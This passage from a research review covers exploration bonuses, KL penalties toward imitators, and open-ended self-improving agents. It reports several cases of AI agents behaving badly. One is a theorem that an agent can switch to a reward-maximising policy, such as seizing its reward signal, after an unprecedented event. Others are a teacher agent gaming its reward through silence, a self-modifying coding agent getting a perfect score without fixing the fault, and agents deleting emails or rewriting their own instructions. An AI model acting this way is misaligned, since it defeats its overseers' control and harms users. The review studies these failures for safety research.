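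The original model solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once in 64 attempts. After training on correctness alone, it solved 81, gaining five and losing one. With the bonus, it solved 78, gaining four and losing three, but a memory conflict on the shared computers had stopped that run at step 700 of 1,000. The run without the bonus also solved 78 at step 850, so the shorter training could explain the whole difference. Zhai and colleagues call the comparison indicative only, but it does show that the model could learn to solve new questions without a bonus. They suggest that the bonus could add little because the original model already tried about 40 different sequences of searches in 64 attempts.

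Variety can also come from changing the task reward. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that exploration bonuses need careful balancing against the task reward. They instead train for the chance that at least one of K answers is right. A right answer then earns credit only to the extent that the other K − 1 would have failed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, that happens with probability

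(1 − p)^(K − 1)

With K = 8, this is 70% for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and under 1% for one it solves half the time. Training therefore concentrates on rare successes, and a wrong answer gets no reward for being unusual.

### Varied sampling and curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (November 2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues argued that researchers are misusing the word "curiosity". The co-authors include Schmidhuber, who proposed the two curious systems of 1991. They say that a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions and improve those predictions as it observes the results. It must also choose actions partly for what it expects to learn, and keep what it has learned after the observations have left its context (the text the model can still read).

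An agent studying a new material is only sampling if it generates many varied hypotheses and tests them in arbitrary order. A curious agent would work out which experiment best distinguishes the hypotheses, run it, and use the result to choose the next. Amayuelas and colleagues say CDE has the wrong prediction target, because its bonus measures surprise at the model's own text, not at anything in the environment.

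One objection is that reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the model learns from what it finds. They reply that these changes happen between training episodes, whereas curiosity has to guide the agent while it is choosing what to do. A deployed model with fixed weights can read new observations, but the function that turns text into predictions stays the same. They accept that a model can learn temporarily from text in its context, but this learning disappears with the text, and the model doesn't choose its actions in order to learn more.

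The criticism applies well to the surprise bonus but is less convincing for disagreement between critics. Each critic predicts the score that a checking program will give, which comes from outside the model. Its predictions improve during training, though not within an episode.

A bonus for improbable text, whether or not it counts as curiosity, can lead a language model to untested states, because the model's state is the text so far. These states are mostly unusual lines of reasoning about problems the developers supplied. An agent rewarded for learning about its environment would also have a reason to try unfamiliar commands and see what they do. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) moves towards this kind of reward by penalising observations that add nothing to the agent's knowledge of the state.

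### Refusals after training with a bonus

No published study appears to have measured refusals or other learned safeguards before and after training with a curiosity bonus. Dai and colleagues tested only on mathematics, and they started from a base model, which has had no separate training to refuse harmful requests.

The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) without a curiosity bonus. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,418 harmful or provocative prompts before and after RLVR on mathematics or code. The rate of harmful answers fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, whereas it rose by about 25 points after supervised training on worked examples of reasoning.

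Results varied between the models in the average. On the largest set, with 1,000 prompts, a mathematics model with weak safeguards improved from 63% harmful answers to 53% or 38%, depending on the training run. But a 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions got worse, from 9.9% to 15.7%. This model started with stronger safeguards, so its result is more relevant to whether training preserves them. Supervised training raised the same model's rate much more, to between 27% and 50%.

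Cho and colleagues also prove that RLVR leaves average safety unchanged if an answer's safety is statistically independent of its success at the task. A novelty bonus would make this assumption harder to satisfy because, as in preference training, it can favour rare compliance over a model's usual refusals. This would apply directly only if the training problems included harmful requests, and CDE's cap would then remove the bonus for any answer the checker scored as zero. With ordinary mathematics problems, training could weaken refusals only by changing how the model behaves on other kinds of text.

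There is some evidence that such side effects can happen. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, models trained with the bonus added directly to DAPO did worse on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions than they had before training. The drops were modest, and the tests did not cover refusals. But the checker scored only mathematics, so training could not detect or repair damage to other abilities, and refusals would be just as vulnerable.

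A bonus for unusual reasoning could also affect how a model reasons about a harmful request. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts, without a curiosity bonus. When the reasoning became harmful, the final answer tended to become more harmful too, instead of returning to safety. So a safeguard that usually works at the start of an answer may not correct harmful reasoning later.

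A direct test would be to take a model that reliably refuses harmful requests and train two copies on the same problems, one with the bonus and one without. Comparing how the copies respond to harmful requests would show the bonus's effect on refusals, and repeating both runs with a KL penalty would show how much the penalty protects them.

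## A penalty toward a learned imitator in situations without precedent

A KL penalty is only as trustworthy as its reference policy. For a language model, the reference usually descends from a base model that learned to predict text written by people, so a policy close to it should behave roughly as those people would. But the base model is only an imitator, and it can be wrong about what they would do. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that after an event that has never happened before, a penalty towards an imitator can give a very weak guarantee that the policy will behave as the imitated people would. The work appeared at a conference in July 2025 under the same title (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025).

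### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Suppose a person never deletes a customer's files. An imitator that has watched this person can't rule out deletion, so it gives it a probability of 0.5%. The KL divergence of the person from the imitator is −ln(0.995), or about 0.005, so the imitator is excellent by the usual measure. An agent that copies the imitator exactly will delete the files about once in 200 occasions. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because it sometimes does what the person never does. Cohen and colleagues show that such an example exists for any tolerance, however small.

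The problem comes from the asymmetry of the KL divergence. Training on recorded behaviour makes KL(person ‖ imitator) small, which ensures that the imitator gives a reasonable probability to whatever the person does. It hardly discourages the imitator from giving a little probability to things the person never does. The penalty on the agent uses KL(agent ‖ imitator), so the agent can build on that little probability. Deleting the files every time would cost it ln(200), or about 5.3 nats. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.)

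In a familiar situation, more data raises the penalty for deletion. An imitator trained on n occasions without a deletion might assign a probability of 1/(n + 2) to a deletion on the next occasion. The penalty for deleting with certainty is then 6.9 nats after 1,000 occasions and 13.8 after a million, and each tenfold increase in data adds 2.3 nats. In a new kind of situation, the imitator has no such record.

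### Little constraint in novel situations

The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that might be producing the person's actions. It initially gives a program L bits long a weight proportional to 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the person. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and real computers can only approximate it.

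An *event* is any condition on the history so far, and it is *unprecedented* if it has never held before. One example that Cohen and colleagues give is that the agent's next action will probably send an email to the White House. The agent has a goal, such as the highest possible total reward over its lifetime. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Take any program that might describe the person. Write a twin that behaves identically until the event happens, and from then on searches for a policy that nearly maximises the agent's goal and follows it.
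2. The twin is longer than the original only by the code that describes the event, the goal and the search. If this code takes Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make the same predictions. No amount of data from that period can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When the event happens for the first time, the twins together therefore hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's belief. The imitator must give at least that share of its probability to the near-optimal policy.
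5. An agent that now follows this policy incurs a KL divergence of at most Δ bits over the rest of its life.

Written out, the bound is

cost ≤ K(event) + K(goal) + K(threshold) + d bits

where K is the length of the shortest program that computes something. The goal is short to describe if it is simply the sum of all rewards. The threshold tells the search when a policy is good enough, and Cohen and colleagues concede that its length is harder to interpret. The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few if-statements.

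The total penalty doesn't grow with the length of the agent's life, because the imitator treats the agent's actions as further evidence about the person. After the agent switches to the new policy, the twins keep predicting correctly and gain weight, so each further step adds a smaller penalty.

Suppose the whole description takes 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A lifetime limit of 20 nats might still prevent the switch. But a limit of 0.001 nats per step, which looks very strict, allows a total of 1,000 nats over a million steps, which is more than enough. The agent can also copy the imitator until the event happens, which uses none of the total, and have all of it available afterwards.

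The theorem is a safety problem only if near-optimal policies are dangerous, which they would not be if the reward were accurate. Cohen and colleagues argue that they often are dangerous, because a reward usually captures only part of what its designers want. An agent in the real world might get the highest possible reward by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. Cohen and colleagues assume that such strategies exist, that no safer strategy earns nearly as much, and that the agent is clever enough to find them.

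Changing the measure of distance doesn't obviously help. Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved from some outcomes to others. With a limit of 1%, an agent could move 1% of its probability to a catastrophic action that the reference never takes. A KL limit would prohibit this, since the divergence would be infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a total variation limit, the agent raises the probability only of actions that are optimal for its goal, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted person. They therefore consider KL the better measure and attribute the problem to the imitator.

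A KL penalty can also fail because of errors in the reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if these errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. For instance, an agent could give 1% of its probability to an answer that the reference gives one time in a trillion. This adds only about 0.22 nats to the KL divergence, but if the reward model mistakenly gives that answer 10,000 points, the average reward rises by 100. The errors measured in existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so this failure may be uncommon for now.

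### Why more data helps so slowly

The bound doesn't include the number of actions the imitator has watched. More data helps only because simple events stop being unprecedented, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time in the last month with the simplest one in your second month of life. The recent one is probably more complicated, but not by much given the many years of experience between them.

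They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm and the logarithm of the logarithm. The proof uses the event of reaching step number T, which can happen only once and takes about as many bits to describe as T itself. Most numbers near a trillion take about 40 bits, but "ten to the twelfth" is much shorter. However long the agent has been running, some larger number with a short description lies ahead.

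That number may be too large for the agent ever to reach, so the clock alone doesn't show that a simple event will happen within a realistic lifetime. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, because the cars still regularly meet road conditions that have no precedent in their developers' enormous datasets.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that was close to the state of the art at the time but is now far behind. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral played the student. After each of the student's replies, the agent received a reward from 0 to 1, which a small program set by scoring how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was also Mixtral, playing the teacher.

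A fixed penalty per token didn't work well. The agent either ignored the penalty once it had found a high-reward strategy, or never started learning because the penalty was too strong. The researchers therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the conversation. For each token, the network set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixed the network's output with Mixtral's to use that amount. The researchers ran three final training runs with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because the agent had learned too little.

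With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. Empty turns use few tokens, so many fit into one conversation, and the teacher switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more. Most of the penalty came in the first few turns, after which Mixtral predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher couldn't make every reply empty, but it used almost the whole budget trying and had moderate success.

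GPT-3.5, another older model, compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10 nats | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20 nats | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

If an agent shows a behaviour every time with a penalty of 10 nats, that behaviour must have a probability of at least e^(−10) under the reference, or about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who keeps saying nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If so, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral. This is a plausible guess, because nobody can calculate how likely real teachers are to respond this way.

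The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations and kept the total budget the same, which halved the average divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. The lower average per token did not make the agent behave more like Mixtral, and the researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead.

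The experiment supports the claim that an agent can find a simple behaviour to which the imitator still assigns some probability, and make it permanent. It doesn't test whether the imitator will assign some probability to a behaviour because it maximises reward. Silence is simple whatever the reward is, but the behaviour in the theorem is simple because a short program can find it by searching for reward. The conversation also contained no unprecedented event for the agent to wait for. Cohen and colleagues say that both Mixtral and their training method were too weak to show the full effect.

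More recent evidence suggests that the penalty is useful in ordinary conditions. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents to operate software through its screens, with and without a small KL penalty. Training rewards were similar either way, but scores on recorded tasks predicted performance on live ones much better with the penalty (a correlation of 0.89) than without it (0.63). This suggests that the penalty keeps an agent nearer to the situations its tests cover, which is encouraging for safety testing. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens once the agent is outside those situations.

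### References that are too sure of themselves

The idealised imitator stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, but neural networks can become overconfident there. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with simulated robots. The reference policies learned from an expert's recorded movements. In each state, the reference gives a normal distribution over actions, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. σ₀ should rise in states unlike the recordings, but with ordinary training it shrank towards zero there.

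If the agent's own policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5. The divergence is 1.9 nats if σ₀ is 1, 12.5 if σ₀ is 0.1, and about 1,300 if σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty therefore pushes the agent hardest to copy the reference in states where the reference has no data and its mean is little more than a guess.

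Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by keeping the mean fixed and making the reference more certain. The penalty and the training updates grew very large, and the agent learned badly or stopped learning. Setting a minimum for σ₀ didn't solve the problem, but using a Gaussian process did. This is a statistical model whose uncertainty rises with distance from its data. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the researchers gave several references the same mean and changed only how uncertain each one was. The agent succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process's uncertainty, and at most 20% of the time with estimates from neural networks, including groups of networks trained separately. The Gaussian process was slower, taking 46.5 seconds per round of training with 15,000 data points, compared with 12 for a neural network.

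The Gaussian process is clearly the better reference for performance. It keeps the agent close to the expert's behaviour near the recordings and leaves it free to explore elsewhere, as Rudner and colleagues intended. But the agent exploits that same freedom in the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. An overconfident reference doesn't allow this freedom in unfamiliar states, but it holds the agent to actions that no expert demonstrated there, which could itself be dangerous. Neither kind of reference can provide information about what the trusted person would do in those states.

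### Waiting for an unprecedented event or causing one

Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that has no exploration bonus and waits for an unprecedented event. An agent with an exploration bonus would have a reason to cause such events. This is an inference from the theorem, and none of the experiments here tested it by combining a novelty bonus with a penalty toward a learned imitator.

Suppose the imitator gives a probability of one in a thousand to the action that would cause the event. Taking this action with certainty produces a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, which reduces the reward by 0.69 if the penalty's weight β is 0.1. A count bonus of 1 for a first visit outweighs this loss, so it can lead the agent into the new situation, where a near-optimal policy may incur only a small penalty.

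The bonus matters most for an agent that doesn't plan far ahead, in a place where little changes by itself. If simple unprecedented events happen often anyway, the bonus only makes one happen sooner. A far-sighted agent might cause such an event without any bonus, if it foresaw how much reward it could collect afterwards. Exploration could even make the imitator more reliable, as long as people take over in the new situations and the imitator learns from what they do.

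The same reasoning suggests discouraging novelty. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that considers the most probable models of its world, enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy whose worst result across these models is best. They reversed the idea behind an earlier agent, which planned for the best case in order to explore. Because their agent won't explore by itself, it hands control to a mentor when a guess drawn from its beliefs suggests that the mentor could earn much more.

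Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause an unprecedented event before its mentor does. The designers must have allowed for that class of event when they chose the agent's set of models, but they don't have to name the event or know that it is dangerous. The guarantee also covers harmless events, so the agent would never try a better method that its mentor hadn't already tried. Mentee, the agent that explores only through its mentor, has no such guarantee when it acts on its own beliefs.

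### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a hypothesis about how the person acts if the hypothesis has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all hypotheses with at least as much weight. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the person chooses instead of the imitator.

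Suppose two hypotheses remain and two actions are possible. In a familiar state, the first hypothesis gives the actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the second gives them 60% and 40%. The imitator takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 60% and 30%, and requests help the remaining 10% of the time. In an unfamiliar state, the first hypothesis gives 90% and 10%, and the second gives 10% and 90%. The lower probabilities are 10% each, so the imitator requests help 80% of the time.

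With this change, the twins may still be among the hypotheses, but they can no longer raise the probability of an action, which is what the theorem relies on. If the true description of the person is also among the hypotheses, the minimum is never higher than the person's true probability, so an agent within a given KL limit of this imitator is within the same limit of the person. For example, if the person's probability of taking an action is zero, the minimum is also zero, and an agent that took the action would have an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as going from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

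The guarantee holds as long as the true hypothesis stays in the set, which it always does with a probability of at least

1 − α/w

where w is the weight the true hypothesis had at the start. If w is one in a million, α has to be 10⁻⁸ for a probability of 99%. The designers don't know w, so they have to estimate it, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda can offer no general advice on how. The true hypothesis must also be in the set to begin with, which they admit is unrealistic in many cases.

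A smaller α makes the imitator safer but also makes it ask more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the probability of asking falls towards zero, in the sense that the sum of its cubes over unlimited time is finite:

expected sum of (chance of asking)³ ≤ number of actions × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

With two actions and the values above, the right-hand side is about 5 × 10³¹, so the imitator could have a more than 50% chance of asking on each of 4 × 10³² occasions without exceeding the bound.

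It did far better in a small test, in which the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Each client wanted four features, such as a Michelin star, to appear with particular probabilities, and would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match. The imitator had about half a million hypotheses about the travel agent's choices. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request, it queried the travel agent about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. This was an easy case, because the true hypothesis was in the set and every client's tastes stayed the same.

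### How many questions it would take

When michaelcohen (2021) presented the method on an internet forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the researcher Paul Christiano objected that the imitator might need to ask too many questions. He was worried about hypotheses that, like the twins in the theorem, predict the person perfectly until a certain moment and then predict something catastrophic. If that moment were different for each hypothesis, the imitator might need a separate question to eliminate each one.

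The number of questions then depends on how much weight such hypotheses have compared with the true one. Christiano thought that, for models a trillion bits long, describing the person correctly might easily take 100 bits more than describing an effective impostor. The impostors would then outweigh the true hypothesis by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and no one could ask that many questions.

Cohen replied that an impostor's description should be longer than the true model's, because an impostor has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. Cohen added that impostors would tend to deviate at the same few important moments, so one question could eliminate many of them. Christiano answered that a program can be shorter than one of its own parts, for instance if it finds that part by searching, and that capable impostors would avoid deviating when the imitator is very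 likely to ask. They didn't settle how large the ratio is, and how practical the method is depends heavily on it.

Christiano also pointed out that efficient learning methods usually run one hypothesis at a time, so keeping many could multiply the computation needed for every decision. Cohen and colleagues agree that nobody knows how to build a practical version. They suggest a group of separately trained networks as a possible first step, but are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible. Rudner and colleagues' door-opening results support this caution, since groups of networks were too confident there as well.

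Even a perfect version would have drawbacks. In some states the imitator may permit no action, and the agent then has to stop or ask. Someone must be available to answer, possibly for as long as the agent runs. The limit also keeps the agent from finding strategies that no person would plausibly have used, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to allow performance somewhat beyond human level but not the best possible. It would affect exploration much like subtracting a novelty signal from the reward, because the agent has the least freedom to act where the hypotheses disagree.

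Their proposal restrains an agent that pursues a reward, but a system that only imitates humans may need less restraint. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine and reject six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would by itself threaten humanity with extinction.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing language models. It needs several models, of which s are safe, though nobody has to know which ones. A randomly chosen model proposes an answer, and the program computes the probability that each model gives this answer. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all of them. If it rejects R answers in a row, it gives no answer.

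Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models assign an answer probabilities of 1%, 1.2% and 2%, it has a 79% chance of being accepted. If one model assigns it 20% and the other two assign it one in a billion each, the chance is about one in 67 million. Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. With R = 10 and an average risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

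The method returns no answer when the models have too little in common. This can happen even if all of them are harmless, because a good answer can be worded in many ways. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, ten attempts end without an answer about 90% of the time. Agreement is also poor evidence of safety when the models share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues note that some prompts designed to defeat safeguards work on many models. An unprecedented situation could also make many models fail together if they learned from similar data and generalise from it in the same wrong way.

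## Open-ended agents designed to keep producing novelty

Most agents meet an unprecedented situation only occasionally, but developers design *open-ended* systems to keep producing new things for as long as they run, such as game strategies, scientific ideas or better versions of their own code. Novelty is part of the goal in these systems, whereas an exploration bonus is usually a means of finding task reward.

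### Output that stays novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, propose a definition that depends on an observer. The system produces a sequence of *artifacts*, such as aircraft designs. The observer studies the first t artifacts and then predicts a later one, number T. Let error(t, T) stand for the expected error of that prediction. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

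- Novelty: for every t and every later T, some artifact after T has a larger expected error than T does.
- Learnability: the expected error for artifact T falls whenever the observer studies more of the artifacts before it.

For example, error(t, T) = T − t meets both conditions. An observer who has studied 10 designs is off by 2 on the 12th and by 10 on the 20th. After studying 18 designs, the same observer is off by only 2 on the 20th.

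Television noise doesn't meet the definition, for one of two reasons. If each pixel of the static is black or white with equal probability, an observer who has learned this will find the millionth frame exactly as hard to predict as the next one, so the static isn't novel. If the television instead keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the observer may see something novel each time, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

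The same system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. An engineering student would find the designs novel and could learn from them, but a mouse couldn't learn anything from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace wouldn't find them novel. Similarly, a language model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that dataset, though it may seem so to people, who can't remember that much. A system can also stop being open-ended over time. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, showed little that was new after about a month of training.

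### How long a safety check stays valid

An open-ended system's novelty is judged relative to an observer, unlike the novelty that an exploration bonus rewards. If that observer is the person running the safety tests, the system will always produce later outputs that are harder to predict from the test record.

In the simple case above, suppose a tester has studied the first 100 outputs and can judge an output reliably if the prediction error is at most 20. The tester can then judge outputs up to number 120, but this gives no grounds for trusting number 1,000. Because the system is learnable, the tester can extend this range by studying newer outputs, but has to keep doing so for as long as the system runs and keep up with its pace.

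*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a condition on risk. A safety check made at time t fails to carry over if the estimated risk of one future output is below the acceptable level and that of a later output is above it. The estimated risk is the harm the observer expects from an output, given what the observer knows at time t. The condition therefore describes a danger that the observer can already suspect. It would miss a later output that does far more harm than anyone expected, which is arguably the more serious case.

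Novelty alone doesn't make an output harmful, since the thousandth aircraft design may be surprising and safe. Learnable outputs can still be unsafe, because Hughes and colleagues let the observer decide which features are worth predicting. An observer who predicts only the test scores of new programs could find the programs learnable while knowing very little about their side effects.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

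Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replace the proof with a test. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
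2. A language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The language models inside the agents stay the same throughout. Only the code around them changes, including their instructions and tools. The selection program picks each parent with a probability proportional to

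1/(1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + working children)

The first factor favours agents with high scores. Zhang and colleagues call the second a novelty bonus, and it works like a count bonus, except that it counts an agent's children instead of visits. Among agents with no children, one that solves half its tasks gets a weight of 0.5, and one that solves a fifth gets 0.047. Once the stronger agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the selection program becomes slightly more likely to pick the weaker one.

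Zhang and colleagues based this rule on Go-Explore, the program that returned to stored game states and explored from there. The novelty bonus guides the search, as in Go-Explore, and doesn't reward the coding agents for doing anything unusual. The rule also doesn't check whether a child behaves differently from its parent, so "novelty" here means only that the search has seldom built on an agent.

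After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, which involve fixing real software, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the system. Its Polyglot scores come from a smaller set of 50 tasks. The search also used these tasks to compare agents, so the best agent's score on them is probably somewhat inflated.

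| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the highest-scoring parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Picking only the highest-scoring parent lowered the results on both benchmarks. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the difference there is unlikely to be chance. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents but later led to better agents. A search that always built on the current leader would have abandoned both lines, which may explain the lower results.

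Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolated environments with time limits and limited network access, and recorded every change. The agents could edit their own code but not the selection rule. The researchers found no harmful behaviour in the main experiments. In a separate run aimed at a different fault, one agent earned a perfect score without fixing it.

The benchmarks measured programming ability and didn't test refusals or any other learned safeguard. Freezing the language model keeps its safety training intact, but the agents' new instructions and tools change the text the model reads, and so its state. A self-modifying agent could therefore put an unchanged model into states its developers never tested, though these experiments didn't check for this. Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, misalignment could grow from one generation to the next. They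 also suggest including safety in the score, so that the search would select for it.

Later systems allow more to change. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to *Darwin Gödel Machine* that rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that Hyperagents can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. Each of these changes makes it harder for developers to know in advance which system they need to test.

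### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that the main difficulty is that designers of open-ended systems influence the results only indirectly. In ordinary training, a designer who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy, whereas in open-ended search the designer sets up conditions that might lead to something valuable, without specifying what.

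Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this with biological evolution, treating it as if a designer had wanted beneficial intelligence. The incentive to survive and reproduce did not directly reward intelligence, yet it eventually produced humans, who developed desires of their own. Hunger once helped people survive, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or addiction than from starvation. People also use birth control, and they pursue art and justice for reasons other than having more children.

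Most safety research treats a gap between a system's training incentive and its eventual goals as a failure. Ecoffet and colleagues think the gap can be desirable, because much of what people value came from humans going beyond what evolution selected for. But a designer can't count on the gap being good.

The record of human attempts to steer evolution is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, whereas an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Breeders can check each generation before choosing the next one and keep the foxes in cages. Neither is possible once a species is released into the wild, which is a reason to test open-ended systems in isolation.

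One research problem that Ecoffet and colleagues propose is how a search can find good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple benchmark, they suggest finding as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever running one that makes the robot crash into a wall. The Martian rover had height data to help it avoid danger, but an open-ended search through computer programs usually has no comparable data. They offer few firm recommendations and say that nobody yet knows whether the tension between creativity and control can be resolved.

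### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues go further, arguing that safety work must come before developers deploy open-ended agents. In their view, one round of tests can't be enough when a system's abilities, and perhaps its values, keep changing. Failures would also be hard to trace, because a small early change can redirect the whole process. They recommend continuous testing, isolated environments and limits on how far each new output may differ from earlier ones.

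Another proposal is to restrict exploration to a small region around behaviour known to be safe. If the region never grows, the system will probably run out of novelty and stop being open-ended. If it does grow, each extension needs new evidence of safety, as with the rover. Limiting the size of each step has a similar weakness, because many small steps can add up to a large change.

Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. They give examples but no proof. The rover experiment is evidence against a strict version, because even the most cautious rover learned more than the unrestricted one. A weaker version is more plausible, because among the cautious rovers, those that accepted more risk learned more.

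The paper supports its warning with several recent incidents, most of them involving OpenClaw, an autonomous agent that people connect to their own accounts. One OpenClaw agent managing an email inbox had been told to ask for confirmation before acting. It lost that instruction when it condensed its working memory, and it began deleting emails. Another reportedly scheduled regular changes to its own instructions, and nobody noticed for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues also cite changes in behaviour over time on MoltBook, a large community of agents, and 512 security vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills.

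None of these accounts mentions a reward for novelty. Sheth and colleagues call the incidents "precursor dynamics" and acknowledge that fully open-ended systems aren't yet in wide use. The email case is still relevant to untested states, because the agent's safe behaviour depended on a sentence in its text, and it reached a dangerous state after losing that sentence during a long task. These incidents are good evidence that developers should test long-running agents after their memory or instructions change, but they can't show that seeking novelty adds to the danger.

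### The case for open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues argue that any superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended, because it must make discoveries that people couldn't have predicted but can learn from. Their best example is AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself. It found moves that experts would rarely have chosen, and experts improved by studying them. Further training still produced new strategies that beat those experts. AlphaGo could do this only in Go. Hughes and colleagues want to extend the process to science and technology by combining language models with methods for producing and testing new ideas.

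Hughes and colleagues also see open-endedness as necessary for safety, because people will need new solutions to manage the risks of powerful AI. Their goal includes human understanding, since a system is no longer open-ended for people who can't learn from its output. Developers who want open-endedness therefore have a reason to care about explanation, though they may not succeed at it. The dangers that Hughes and colleagues list include misuse of discoveries and systems that act on the world before anyone has understood the results.

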